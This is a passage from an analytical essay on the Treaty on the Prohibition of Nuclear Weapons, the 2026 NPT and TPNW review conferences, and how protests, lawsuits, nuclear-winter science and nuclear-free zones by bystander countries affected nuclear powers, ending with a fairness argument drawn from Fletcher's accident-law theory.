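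A state that joins the treaty promises never to develop, test, make, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. It also promises not to let another state station them on its territory, and not to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to do what the treaty forbids. A nuclear-armed state can join before disarming, but it must take its weapons out of service at once and destroy them by an agreed deadline under international supervision. Any party can withdraw on a year's notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests.

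Many countries with good reason to complain have stayed out of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The *NPT Briefing Book 2026* lists Indonesia as a full party as of March 2026, but not Switzerland, Egypt, Argentina or Australia. The first three had voted for the text in 2017. Of the six countries that campaigned together in the 1980s, only Mexico had ratified the treaty. Tanzania had signed without ratifying, and Argentina, Greece, India and Sweden had done neither.

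### Deterrence as a threat to outsiders

The nuclear powers' standard reply was that humanitarian arguments ignored security. In 2023 the TPNW's members began a consultation on their own security concerns, which Austria coordinated and reported on in 2025. The members then told one of their working groups, which recruits new states, to use the report's recommendations. In their declaration that year, they argued that nuclear deterrence itself endangers the security of countries that take no part in it.

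The members argued that deterrence works only if there is a real chance that someone will carry out the nuclear threat, so it is "posited on the very existence of nuclear risk". If someone did carry it out, the harm would spread beyond the countries involved. A government that relies on deterrence therefore protects itself partly by putting others at risk. The members concluded that every state has "an urgent security interest" in eliminating nuclear weapons, whether it owns them, relies on an ally's or opposes them. They also rejected the idea that a state can threaten to use nuclear weapons "responsibly".

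This goes further than the non-aligned leaders did in the 1980s. At Delhi they complained that bystanders had lost control of their own fate and asserted their right to live. The TPNW's members make their claim in terms of national security, as defence ministries do. If Poland can cite its security as a reason to want American nuclear protection, Indonesia can just as realistically cite its own as a reason to object.

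The argument shows that deterrence imposes some risk on outsiders, but not that it makes them less safe overall, since it may also prevent wars that would have hurt them. Their danger depends on both how likely a war is and how much damage it would do, and the declaration deals mainly with the damage. Supporters of the declaration would answer that the nuclear-armed states made this trade-off for everyone without asking.

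### What the treaty's opponents say

China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, which rarely agree about nuclear weapons, issued a joint statement against the TPNW in October 2018. They predicted that it would "not result in the elimination of a single weapon", and so far it has not. NATO repeated the point in December 2020.

The treaty's supporters never expected quick results. They hope that a ban will make nuclear weapons as disreputable as poison gas and that public pressure will then lead governments to give them up. In September 2020, 56 former leaders and ministers from 20 NATO countries, Japan and South Korea published a letter urging their governments to join. Two of them had been secretary-general of NATO. None of those governments has joined. The comparison with poison gas also has a weakness, because the United States and Russia helped negotiate the chemical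 weapons ban, unlike the nuclear one, and then destroyed their declared stocks.

The five powers preferred a gradual approach, which they said had already produced deep cuts. The American delegation in Vienna said the United States had reduced its arsenal by 85 percent since 1967. That reduction is a far better record than the TPNW's, but most of the world's cuts came in the 1990s, and the number of warheads available for use is growing again.

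NATO also objected that the TPNW "lacks any rigorous or clear mechanisms for verification". This is partly fair, because the treaty does not require states without nuclear weapons to adopt the International Atomic Energy Agency's stricter inspection system, which gives inspectors more access to places a state has not declared. It does require them to accept the agency's standard inspections and to keep any stricter ones they have already agreed to. Austria and nine other countries had already argued in 2019 that the treaty preserves the NPT's standard and legally requires states that already meet higher standards to keep them.

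The TPNW requires more of a country giving up nuclear weapons. Inspectors would have to be able to give credible assurance that no undeclared nuclear material remained anywhere in the country. The treaty leaves the choice of inspectors and the detailed plan to be decided later, and in 2025 its members were still working on whom to appoint. Any workable plan would have to fit a particular arsenal, so it is hard to see how the negotiators could have written one without its owner taking part. Still, no government will dismantle its weapons on the basis of an inspection system that does not yet exist.

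Critics also often complain that the pressure falls on democracies. Campaigners can lobby members of parliament in Berlin or Tokyo, but they can do very little in Moscow, Beijing or Pyongyang. For example, every signatory of the 2020 letter came from an American ally. If the campaign succeeded only in those countries, the West would give up its protection while its rivals kept their weapons. British officials said much the same about the Six Nation Initiative in 1984.

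Supporters can reply that the rules are the same for everyone. Kazakhstan, a military ally of Russia, has joined. The TPNW's members objected in 2025 to nuclear weapons on the soil of non-nuclear states, which covers Russian weapons in Belarus as well as American ones in Germany. But the members have been reluctant to name Russia. The chair of the 2022 Vienna conference named it, citing nuclear threats by leading Russian politicians, but the members' 2025 declaration condemned "any and all nuclear threats" without saying who had made them. The Belgrade conference was similarly cautious about Soviet tests in 1961. Naming no one may help to keep a large group together, but it leaves the charge of one-sidedness largely unanswered.

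Governments that feel threatened object to the ban mainly because they think they need deterrence. NATO said the ban "does not reflect the increasingly challenging international security environment". After Russia invaded Ukraine, the 2022 chair argued against deterrence, saying that nuclear weapons had emboldened Russia to start a major war. But Russia's neighbours mostly concluded that they wanted nuclear protection. Finland entered NATO in 2023 and Sweden in 2024, though both had joined Austria's 2015 statement that nuclear weapons should never be used under any circumstances.

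The former leaders had argued in their letter that a country could join the TPNW and remain in NATO, and neither treaty expressly prevents this. But such a country could no longer encourage its allies to possess nuclear weapons, let alone to use them in its defence, so it would give up the nuclear protection that Finland and Sweden had just sought.

The five powers' weakest objection was that the new treaty contradicted the NPT and risked undermining it. Austria and its partners pointed out that both treaties have the same final aim, and every duty in the TPNW is compatible with the NPT's requirements for states without nuclear weapons. The last three NPT review conferences all failed over regional disputes rather than the ban.

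### What the treaty can do to states that never joined

A treaty binds only the states that agree to it, so the TPNW places no legal duty on the United States or Russia. In principle it could contribute to customary law, the rules that states widely follow and accept as binding even without a treaty. A state that objects clearly and consistently while such a rule is forming is generally exempt from it. This helps explain why the five powers said in 2018 that they did not accept "any claim" that the treaty contributes to customary law.

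The members can still make nuclear policy slightly less convenient for others. They can refuse to host weapons, and they have to punish anyone on their territory who helps to make them. An Irish or Malaysian company, for example, could not lawfully supply parts for warheads. If a country such as Germany joined, the American bombs on its soil would have to be removed. No member currently hosts foreign nuclear weapons, so these rules mostly require what the members were already doing.

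None of this protects them from a war between other states. Soot from burning American and Russian cities would reach both Indonesia, which ratified the treaty in 2024, and Argentina, which has not signed it. The treaty's main value to a bystander is political. It gives its members a regular meeting, a group of scientific advisers and an agreed legal position, none of which the non-aligned governments had in 1985.

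### Two review conferences in 2026

The NPT review conference of May 2026 collapsed over Iran, but its drafts had already lost most of what bystander countries wanted. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, wrote four versions in search of a text that all 191 parties could accept. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the early draft criticised the expansion of arsenals and mentioned a successor to New START, a promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and the need for human control over them. The fourth version dropped all of these, along with stronger language on legally binding promises not to attack countries that have no nuclear weapons. The non-aligned summit had demanded such promises in 1983.

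The changes in wording were smaller but went in the same direction. Sethi and Samudra (2026) note that "urge" became "call on" in a passage about disarmament duties, and conclude that the nuclear powers could still set their own pace on disarmament. The fourth draft still kept a weakened passage on the humanitarian consequences of nuclear war. It also mentioned the harm done by nuclear testing, a reference that the news agency IPS singled out as new. An opinion article in InDepthNews quotes the American delegation's closing remark that the NPT is "not the nuclear disarmament treaty", which is hard to reconcile with Article VI. The parties will next review the treaty in 2031.

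The TPNW's first review conference, held in New York from 30 November to 4 December, went more smoothly. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that its members adopted a declaration and nine decisions by consensus. Agreement was much easier because the nine nuclear-armed states stayed away. The treaty now has 75 full members, and another 26 states have signed it without ratifying. A further 46 came as observers, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

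In the declaration, the members challenged "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies" and called nuclear weapons a fundamental threat "to the security of every state". *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026), a report by the Japanese news agency Jiji Press, quotes both phrases. The security argument, the subject of a special consultation three years earlier, is now the members' standard position. They also warned that artificial intelligence in nuclear command and early-warning systems could raise the danger, and asked the nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. The NPT conference had dropped a similar request from its draft in May.

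The conference's president, Xolisa Mabhongo of South Africa, returned to the argument about risk over time, telling delegates that the idea of keeping nuclear weapons "in perpetuity" without anyone ever using them "defies credibility", as quoted in allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). South Africa is an unusual advocate because it once built nuclear weapons and dismantled them voluntarily.

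The other decisions were practical. The members made their 15-member scientific advisory group permanent, according to *TPNW First Review Conference 2026* (Perera, 2026), an analysis on a personal website. They also adopted a plan to recruit more states, according to a message from the campaign leader Melissa Parke, reprinted in nuclear-news' *Exciting conclusion to the Nuclear Ban Treaty review* (2026).

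Money for victims was harder to agree on. Under the treaty, the first duty to help people harmed by nuclear tests falls on the country where they live. The treaty was written to protect bystanders, but two of its members, Kazakhstan and Kiribati, have to pay for the care of people harmed by tests that the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States carried out on their territory. A member that had tested nuclear weapons would be responsible for helping, but no such state has joined. The treaty leaves other states' existing obligations intact.

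An international trust fund would spread the cost. In 2025 the members hoped to set one up at the review conference, "if feasible", but they put it off again and gave the question to a special committee, according to Perera. In the meantime the United Nations will run a service that matches affected communities with governments and organisations willing to help. The service is voluntary, so what it delivers will depend on who offers help.

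Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, told reporters that the conference had influenced the nuclear powers even though they did not attend. Britain had opened an inquiry into the treatment of its nuclear test veterans the week before, and France widened its compensation law for test victims during the conference. Parke said both governments knew the issue was important to the conference. The timing gives her account some support, but British veterans and French Polynesians had been pressing these claims since long before the treaty existed.

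## What did protests and lawsuits by bystander countries achieve?

Protests by bystander countries helped to end open-air nuclear tests, but there is little sign that they ever led to the removal of a warhead. From 1954 onwards, these countries made speeches, filed lawsuits, issued scientific warnings and closed ports. A nuclear power that later did what the protesters wanted may have had its own reasons, so crediting the protests requires evidence of a connection, such as records of officials' discussions or a change of plan that is hard to explain otherwise.

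### Fallout and the 1963 test ban

The American hydrogen bomb that contaminated the Japanese fishing boat in March 1954 had a yield of 15 megatons, about two and a half times what its designers expected. Its fallout also landed on 236 Marshall Islanders on nearby atolls. The boat's radio operator died that September, and in January 1955 the United States paid Japan $2 million without accepting legal liability.

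Nehru responded on 2 April with a statement to the Indian parliament, recorded in the House of the People's *Parliamentary Debates* (1954). He said hydrogen bombs affected everyone, "whether we are involved in wars or power blocs or not". He wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to agree to a "standstill" on test explosions, even if a halt to production took longer. He also wanted a United Nations subcommittee to start private talks on it at once, and he asked the two governments to publish what they knew or suspected about the weapons' effects. He called on countries without the bomb to speak up because he thought informed world opinion would put the most effective pressure on those that had it.

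The US government considered the idea seriously. A declassified American record, *Chronology of U.S. Study of Nuclear Test Moratorium* (1956), shows that in early April 1954 the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, suggested exploring an end to hydrogen bomb tests, and that President Eisenhower ordered a study. Nehru's speech probably helped, but it wasn't the only cause. On 5 February, before the Bikini explosion and Nehru's speech, Thomas Murray, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, had proposed a moratorium on large tests.

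The study concluded against the idea. The National Security Council's *Proposal for an International Moratorium on Future Tests of Nuclear Weapons* (1954) records that the Defense Department opposed a moratorium in May and the council turned it down in June. In November Dulles talked the French prime minister, Pierre Mendès-France, out of proposing one at the United Nations. Murray kept trying. According to *Moratorium on Further Nuclear Weapons Tests* (Gleason, 1955), a senior White House official called his latest letter "reasonable and temperate" at a meeting in March 1955, but the policy stayed the same.

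Nehru got part of what he wanted on publicity. The Atomic Energy Commission published a statement on fallout in February 1955, almost a year after the Bikini test. A few days earlier, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, had told the National Security Council (1955) that he had cut references to genetic effects from the draft because so little was known about them.

Meanwhile, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain kept testing. The National Security Archive counts 231 atmospheric tests by the three countries between 1953 and 1958. The fallout also reached their own people. Milk and wheat from the northern states of the US contained radioactive material in 1959, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Strontium-90 was one of the main worries because the body treats it like calcium, so it passes from grass into cows' milk and then into children's bones. Researchers in St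 Louis measured it in baby teeth that parents mailed to them.

The three powers stopped testing in late 1958, but the Soviet Union ended the pause in September 1961. In Moscow after the Belgrade conference, Nehru spent two and a half hours urging Khrushchev to stop testing, according to Time's *The Cold War* (1961). The following month the Soviet Union exploded the largest bomb ever tested. By early 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff had also wanted to resume testing, arguing that the pause was holding back weapons development and endangering national security, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

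On 5 August 1963, the three powers signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty. It allows nuclear tests only underground, and only if no radioactive debris leaves the country. The treaty did less than Nehru's standstill would have, but it addressed the fallout that had harmed people in other countries, and fallout levels dropped steeply in the following years.

American documents on the negotiations, published by the National Security Archive, give direct evidence that outside opinion mattered. They show officials worrying about world opinion and pressure from allies, but also about the progress of Soviet weapons and more countries getting the bomb. In a television address that July, President Kennedy argued that the treaty could reduce tension, reduce fallout, discourage other countries from building nuclear weapons and make the arms race less dangerous. Discouraging other countries was urgent for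 him because China was close to its first test, and he had just told his negotiator in Moscow to find out whether Khrushchev would help to stop it. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also badly frightened both leaders.

By 1963 the United States could also accept a ban on open-air tests without giving up new weapons, because American scientists had carried out their first fully contained underground test in 1957. The Joint Chiefs still objected, and Kennedy discussed their opposition in a taped conversation on 9 July (Acronym Institute, 2007). To win them over, the administration promised a vigorous programme of underground tests. The United States carried out about two-thirds of its roughly 1,050 tests after signing the treaty. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, concludes that the treaty "did little to limit the superpower nuclear arms race", though it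 slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests more expensive.

A ban on all nuclear tests failed partly because the superpowers disagreed about inspections. Instruments abroad can detect an explosion in the open air, but a small underground one can look like an earthquake. The United States wanted to make at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. Eight non-aligned countries, which had joined the disarmament talks in Geneva in 1962, suggested that an international commission of scientists examine suspicious tremors. Both superpowers accepted this as a basis for discussion but then disagreed about what the proposal meant.

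According to The Wire's *Homi Bhabha, Jawaharlal Nehru and the Bomb*, the superpowers largely ignored Nehru in 1954, but he put a test ban firmly on the international agenda. That seems about right. Pressure from outsiders and from worried parents in America helps explain why the powers negotiated about tests at all, but the powers' own interests better explain why they agreed to a ban in 1963 and why they left underground tests out of it.

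### Australia and New Zealand against France

France did not sign the treaty. From 1966 it tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over French Polynesia, in the South Pacific. On 9 May 1973 Australia and New Zealand each sued France at the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states.

Australia argued that France violated Australian sovereignty by depositing radioactive material on its territory without permission, because Australia had the right to decide whether its people should be exposed to man-made radiation. Its case did not rest only on showing that people would fall ill, which would have been hard to prove because the doses were small. Australia asked the judges to declare such tests unlawful and to order France to stop. The non-aligned leaders later made a similar complaint about consent at Delhi.

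France replied that the International Court of Justice plainly had no jurisdiction, and it neither filed arguments nor attended the hearings. The court's outline of the case, *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)*, records that on 22 June 1973 the judges ordered France to avoid tests that caused fallout on Australian or New Zealand territory while they considered the matter. France tested anyway, that summer and the next. New Zealand sent a frigate towards the test area with a cabinet minister on board.

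By the time the International Court of Justice ruled, in December 1974, the French president and several ministers had said publicly that the 1974 tests would be the last in the atmosphere. The judges reasoned that the real aim of both lawsuits was to stop the tests. They held that a government's public promise can bind it legally, even if no other state has promised anything in return, provided that the government meant to be bound. Other states are entitled to rely on its good faith. Since France was now bound to stop, the court found by nine votes to six that Australia's claim "no longer had any object" and gave no decision on it.

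Four of the dissenting judges, including Onyeama and Dillard, argued in their *Joint Dissenting Opinion* that the majority had rewritten Australia's claim. Australia had asked for a declaration that the tests were unlawful as well as an end to them, and a French promise to stop could not supply that declaration. The objection is a strong one for bystanders, because a ruling on the law would have helped the next country as well. The French judge, André Gros, who voted with the majority, pointed out that Australia had earlier let Britain test nuclear weapons in the Australian desert and argued that it could not now apply a different standard to France.

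The two governments got most of the practical result they wanted, since France never tested in the atmosphere again. It is much less clear whether the lawsuit caused this. France announced in June 1974 that its weapons programme had reached a stage at which testing could move underground, and it had already carried out 13 underground tests in Algeria in the 1960s. France also faced other pressure, including trade union boycotts and Peru's decision to break off diplomatic relations. The lawsuit probably made open-air tests politically harder at a time when France was nearly ready to do without them. The judgment turned a policy that a later president could have reversed into a legal duty.

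The duty was narrow. When France announced a new series of underground tests in 1995, New Zealand asked the court to reopen the case. The judges refused by twelve votes to three because the 1974 judgment had dealt only with atmospheric tests.

### The 1996 opinion and the Marshall Islands

The next legal attempt was about nuclear war itself. In December 1994, non-aligned countries, led by Indonesia, persuaded the United Nations General Assembly to ask the court whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The court answered on 8 July 1996 with an advisory opinion, which carries authority but is not binding.

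The judges found no rule specific to nuclear weapons that either generally permitted or completely banned their use. They then applied the ordinary law of war, which forbids attacking civilians or using weapons that cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers. They concluded that using nuclear weapons would "generally" break these rules, but said they could not decide whether it would be lawful in "an extreme circumstance of self-defence", when a state's survival was at stake.

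The fourteen judges divided seven to seven on this passage, and the president, Mohammed Bedjaoui, used his casting vote to adopt it. Three of the seven who voted against it wanted a stronger condemnation, with no possible exception for self-defence, so ten of the fourteen thought that using nuclear weapons was at least generally unlawful.

The opinion also dealt with countries outside a war. Nauru, a small Pacific state, had argued that the law of neutrality protects a country's territory from the effects of weapons as well as from foreign soldiers. If so, smoke or fallout that drifts across a border could break the law just as an invading army does. The judges agreed that neutrality applies in every international war, "whatever type of weapons might be used", but they added "whatever its content", which left open whether it covers drifting smoke. They also reported the view that neutrality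 rules out any weapon whose effects nobody can confine to the warring states. They did not adopt this view because some governments had argued that a small, precise nuclear strike could be lawful, and the judges thought they had too few facts to settle whether such a strike was realistic.

The possible exception for self-defence is awkward for bystanders because it is based on the survival of the state that uses the weapon. A large war might also threaten the survival of a neutral state, and the judges did not explain why the survival of the state using the weapon should matter more.

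The judges agreed unanimously that states have a duty to negotiate disarmament in good faith and to bring the negotiations "to a conclusion", which is stronger than the wording of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. No nuclear power changed its doctrine in response, but campaigners gained a new legal argument.

In April 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had carried out 67 nuclear tests, sued all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice for failing to negotiate seriously on disarmament. It did not ask for money. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's general jurisdiction, so the cases against the other six did not proceed.

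On 5 October 2016 the judges dismissed the remaining three cases without considering disarmament. They can rule only on an existing dispute, and they held that a dispute exists only if the state being sued knew, or must have known, that the other side opposed its conduct. The Marshall Islands pointed to its speech at the Nayarit conference in February 2014, in which it accused the nuclear-armed states of breaking their legal obligations. The judges found the speech too general because it did not specify what any particular government had done wrong. Britain had also not attended the conference. The vote was nine to seven in the Indian and Pakistani cases. In the British case it was eight to eight, and the president's casting vote decided it.

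The dissenters found this test far too formal, since Britain could hardly have doubted the Marshall Islands' position once the lawsuit arrived. A government could in principle meet the test by sending a letter of complaint before suing. But a nuclear power can also refuse to let the court hear bystanders' complaints, even though they cannot opt out of the risk of nuclear war, by withdrawing or limiting its acceptance of the court's jurisdiction. France withdrew its acceptance of the court's general jurisdiction in January 1974, during the Australian case. In 2017 Britain excluded disputes about nuclear weapons unless the other four nuclear powers in the Non-Proliferation Treaty also agreed to take part.

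### Nuclear winter as a warning to the powers themselves

Sagan hoped to persuade the superpowers by appealing to their own survival. In *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, an article in Foreign Affairs, he argued that a climatic disaster might begin at about 500 to 2,000 warheads. An attacker would need two or three warheads for each target to destroy the other side's missiles, bomber bases and command posts, or 2,200 to 4,500 in all. Because this is above the threshold, Sagan thought even an unanswered first strike would be suicidal.

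The obvious remedy was to cut both arsenals until they were too small to cause a nuclear winter. The superpowers together had about 18,000 strategic warheads, so reaching Sagan's threshold meant giving up roughly 90 to 97 percent of them. Sagan also considered easier solutions but thought they were worse. A treaty against targeting cities, for example, would be impossible to verify, because a government could change a missile's target within an hour of the inspectors leaving.

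Sagan expected serious effects in the tropics and the southern hemisphere, and pointed out that many people there would starve from the loss of grain imports even without any cooling. But he based his case for cutting nuclear arsenals on what would happen to the attacker. This made tactical sense, since self-interest might move people who didn't care about countries like Tanzania. It also made his case depend on a threshold for nuclear winter that, as Thompson and Schneider reported three years later, does not seem to exist.

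The American government's own research gave it reason to take the science seriously. In August 1983, scientists at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory finished an internal study of a war with about 6,300 warheads. They found that smoke could cut sunlight in the northern hemisphere by 90 percent or more and cool the land by up to 30°C. According to the National Security Archive's *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War* (2024), the scientists stressed the uncertainties but thought their results broadly agreed with those of Sagan's group.

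Congress then required the Pentagon to report on what nuclear winter meant for policy. In *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate*, Defense Secretary Weinberger (1985) accepted that severe effects were possible. He concluded that existing policy was already right, because the danger made it even more important to prevent war, which was the purpose of deterrence. He added that newer weapons were more accurate and less powerful, so they would start fewer fires, and that missile defences would destroy warheads before they reached any city. He also used nuclear winter to argue against the freeze on nuclear weapons that the Six Nation Initiative had cited it to support two months earlier, saying a freeze would stop the move to smaller warheads.

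Over about twenty years, the number of American nuclear weapons had fallen by some 30 percent and their total explosive power by nearly three-quarters. But Weinberger acknowledged that the policies behind these cuts began "before such effects were under investigation", so the smoke cannot have been the reason for them. The research budget clearly did change, with Defense Department spending on nuclear winter due to rise from $400,000 in 1983 to $2.5 million in 1986. The Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter* reported that Pentagon consultants had also warned that moving people out of the cities would not necessarily help them survive in the long run, but their study was not official policy.

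Rueter and Kalil's *Nuclear Strategy and Nuclear Winter* found the same pattern in the wider American debate. Hawks said that nuclear winter showed the need for more accurate weapons and missile defence, and doves said that it showed the need for arms control. President Reagan fits this pattern fairly well. While explaining why he wanted missile defences in an interview on 11 February 1985, he recalled that volcanic eruptions had once caused snow in July and said of nuclear winter, "It's possible" (Reagan Library, 1985). He had also declared in April 1982, well before Sagan's article, that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" (Wittner, *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*).

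Each government could point to the other's inaction on nuclear winter. The CIA's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984) concluded that Soviet scientists relied almost entirely on American ideas and data, and that Moscow was mainly interested in propaganda against American weapons. It predicted that the research alone would not change Soviet nuclear policy, partly because Soviet leaders saw no change in American weapons programmes. Weinberger told Congress that if the Soviet leaders took the issue seriously, they had so far hidden it.

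The agencies admitted that they did not know what the Soviet leaders privately believed, but they suggested some early signs that might show real worry. One was a large increase in emergency food stocks, since the country would need enough to feed people for about a year. Others were changes in targets or weapon design.

Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in March 1985, later suggested that the warning had influenced him. In Salon's *Mikhail Gorbachev explains what's rotten in Russia* (2000), he said that the American and Russian models had been "a great stimulus to us" to act. In a 1994 interview, he recalled knowing about the nuclear winter report when he took control of the Soviet arsenal. These recollections deserve some weight because he made the decisions. But he gave them many years later, and by 2000 he was running an environmental organisation and talking to an interviewer about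 the environment.

Records from the time suggest that other reasons were stronger. In *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, Zubok quotes Gorbachev telling colleagues before the 1986 Reykjavik summit that the Soviet Union would lose a new arms race "because we are at the limit of our capabilities". He wanted to spend the money on reform at home. The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station that April, which forced Soviet leaders to evacuate whole contaminated towns, also shook them far more visibly than any climate model.

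Historians disagree about how much to credit the scientists. Knoblauch (2014), in *H-Diplo Article Review*, contrasts Lawrence Badash, who concluded that nuclear winter did little to shape policy, with Paul Rubinson, who finds a greater effect in the Soviet Union. Part of Rubinson's evidence concerns dissidents. The peace activist Vladimir Brodsky publicised the theory in Moscow, and the authorities tried him for "aggravated hooliganism". The Soviet government used nuclear winter as propaganda abroad but did not want its own citizens discussing it. This shows that the idea was politically troublesome, but not that it altered a war plan. None of these records contains a case of a missile being withdrawn or a target being dropped because of nuclear winter.

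### Nuclear-free zones and closed ports

Some countries tried to keep nuclear weapons out of their regions. Latin American governments began work on a nuclear-weapon-free zone soon after the Cuban missile crisis and signed the Treaty of Tlatelolco in 1967. Similar treaties followed for the South Pacific in 1985, Southeast Asia in 1995, Africa in 1996 and Central Asia in 2006. Members promise not to make nuclear weapons or let anyone station them on their territory. In an attached protocol, the five recognised nuclear powers can promise in return never to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against members.

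All five recognised nuclear powers have promised not to use nuclear weapons against the members of Latin America's nuclear-weapon-free zone. The United States gave up little by promising this, since it had no wish to attack the region and wanted to keep Soviet missiles out of it. It has signed but not ratified the protocols that would extend the promise to the South Pacific, Africa and Central Asia. As of mid-2025 none of the five had signed the protocol for Southeast Asia, though China had said it was ready to. The main obstacle is that the Southeast Asian zone includes a wide belt of sea off its members' coasts, which might restrict submarines and warships.

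One of the South Pacific protocols bans nuclear testing in the region. For ten years, while France still wanted its test site there, protests across the Pacific did not persuade it to sign. France signed the protocols in March 1996, along with Britain and the United States, two months after finishing its last tests there.

Even a fully ratified promise would cover only a direct attack, not the smoke from a war elsewhere.

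New Zealand went further by closing its harbours to nuclear weapons. It was a military ally of the United States under the ANZUS treaty of 1951, not a neutral country, but most of its voters did not want nuclear weapons in port. David Lange's Labour Party won the July 1984 election on a promise to keep them out. In early 1985 his government turned away an American destroyer, the USS Buchanan. The ship was not nuclear-powered and may well have had no nuclear weapons on board. But American policy was neither to confirm nor to deny their presence on any ship, and Lange would not accept a visit on those terms.

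The United States cancelled joint exercises, shared less intelligence and, in August 1986, suspended its promise to defend New Zealand. It did not impose trade sanctions, which many New Zealanders had feared. American officials were less worried about New Zealand's harbours than about Japan, Denmark and other allies copying the ban. New Zealand put the policy into a 1987 law that also bars nuclear-powered ships.

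New Zealand's ban achieved its direct aim, because the country could decide what entered its ports and it kept to its decision. The ban also removed one reason for an enemy to attack those ports. There is no good evidence that it changed American nuclear policy. President George H. W. Bush announced in September 1991 that the United States would take nuclear weapons off its surface ships, but he did so weeks after a failed coup in Moscow and wanted the Soviet Union to put its own short-range weapons under safer control. Their removal settled much of the original dispute with New Zealand. An American warship visited the country again in 2016, and the ban is still in force.

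### When did the nuclear powers give way?

Bystanders did best when somebody had measured the harm and the nuclear powers could stop causing it without giving up anything they badly wanted.

| What bystanders objected to | Evidence of harm | Cost of the remedy to the powers | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, Soviet and British open-air tests | Measured in milk, wheat and teeth | Low once underground tests worked | Stopped in 1963 |
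| French open-air tests | Measured, but small doses | Low by 1974 | Stopped after 1974 |
| Failure to disarm | A risk of future war | Very high | No change linked to the court cases |
| Nuclear winter | Calculated by models | Very high | More research |
| Nuclear threats to countries in a free zone | A risk of future attack | Usually low | Promises, many unratified |
| Nuclear-armed ships in New Zealand | A risk of attack or accident | Low for one port, high if others copied it | Suspended the alliance |

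The nuclear powers' response seems to have depended more on how much a test ban would limit their weapons programs than on the evidence of harm. By April 1954 doctors were already treating people with radiation sickness, and Nehru's request for a halt to testing was as fair then as it was nine years later. But a ban in 1954 would have ended the development of hydrogen bombs, while the 1963 treaty stopped only the tests that the powers could replace with underground ones.

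Measuring fallout still helped, mainly by bringing in people whom the nuclear powers could not ignore. American parents worried about strontium in milk could vote against Kennedy, unlike the Marshall Islanders. But a nuclear power's own citizens did not have to be harmed for pressure to work, since hardly any of the fallout from France's Pacific tests reached mainland France.

New Zealand's experience shows that a nuclear power may refuse a bystander's simple request because other countries could ask for the same thing. The United States could easily have sent a ship that plainly carried no nuclear weapons, but it refused because it would then have had to do the same for every ally that asked.

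The fairness of a claim does not predict the results nearly as well. The Marshall Islanders had lived through 67 nuclear tests, and few peoples had a stronger moral case, yet their lawsuits failed before the courts considered disarmament. Fairness helped bring countries together and keep them protesting, and without Nehru and those who followed him, the powers might have been slower to offer even a partial test ban. There are only a few cases, though, and the harms that people could measure were mostly the ones that were easy to remedy, so it is hard to tell which of the two qualities mattered more. Bystanders have neither advantage when they protest against the danger of nuclear war itself, because nobody can measure the harm before it happens and removing the danger completely would mean giving up the weapons.

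## Is it unfair to put this risk on bystanders, or does deterrence protect them too?

Nuclear deterrence may protect bystander countries and wrong them at the same time. If it has prevented a third world war, many Indonesians and Tanzanians are probably alive because of it. But the nuclear powers chose the risk for them and set nothing aside to help them if deterrence failed. Whether a particular bystander country is better off with deterrence depends on numbers that nobody knows well, and the answer may differ between Indonesia and Switzerland.

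### A test from accident law

People put each other at risk all the time, so a bystander has to explain what is wrong with this risk in particular. Fletcher (1972) offers one answer in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, a paper on American accident law. He argues that victims have a right to compensation for injuries caused by nonreciprocal risks, meaning risks "greater in degree and different in order" than those the victims impose in return.

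Two pilots flying in the same area endanger each other about equally. If they collide and neither was careless, neither owes the other compensation. A pilot also endangers the people in the houses below, who do not endanger the pilot. If the plane crashes into a house, the owner can claim compensation even if the pilot was not careless.

The test rests on a principle of equal security, which gives everyone a right to as much safety as is compatible with the same safety for everyone else. Most people both create and face the risks of ordinary driving and keeping dogs, so those risks roughly cancel out. Someone who keeps a tiger, however, exposes the neighbours to a risk that they don't impose in return.

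Fletcher thought a nonreciprocal risk could sometimes be allowed to continue, because society may need some people to bear more risk than others, but that its victims had a right to compensation. In a Minnesota case from 1910, a captain kept his ship tied to someone else's dock during a two-day storm, when leaving would have been foolhardy. The ship did $500 worth of damage to the dock. The court agreed that the captain had acted reasonably but still made the ship's owners pay.

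Fletcher contrasted this approach with another that judges also use, which weighs a risk's total benefits against its total harms. If the benefits are greater, the victim gets no compensation. Fletcher (1986), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, later described the reciprocity test as Kantian, since it starts from what each person is owed, and the second test as utilitarian. By the utilitarian test, the nuclear powers would owe Indonesia nothing as long as deterrence did more good than harm worldwide. This test is easier to accept within one country than between countries, because a victim in the same country usually shares the benefits and can vote to change the law.

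### Rivals, allies and outsiders

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union were like the two pilots. Each could destroy the other, so by Fletcher's test neither had grounds to complain about the risk unless the other took unusual chances, for example by handling its weapons carelessly.

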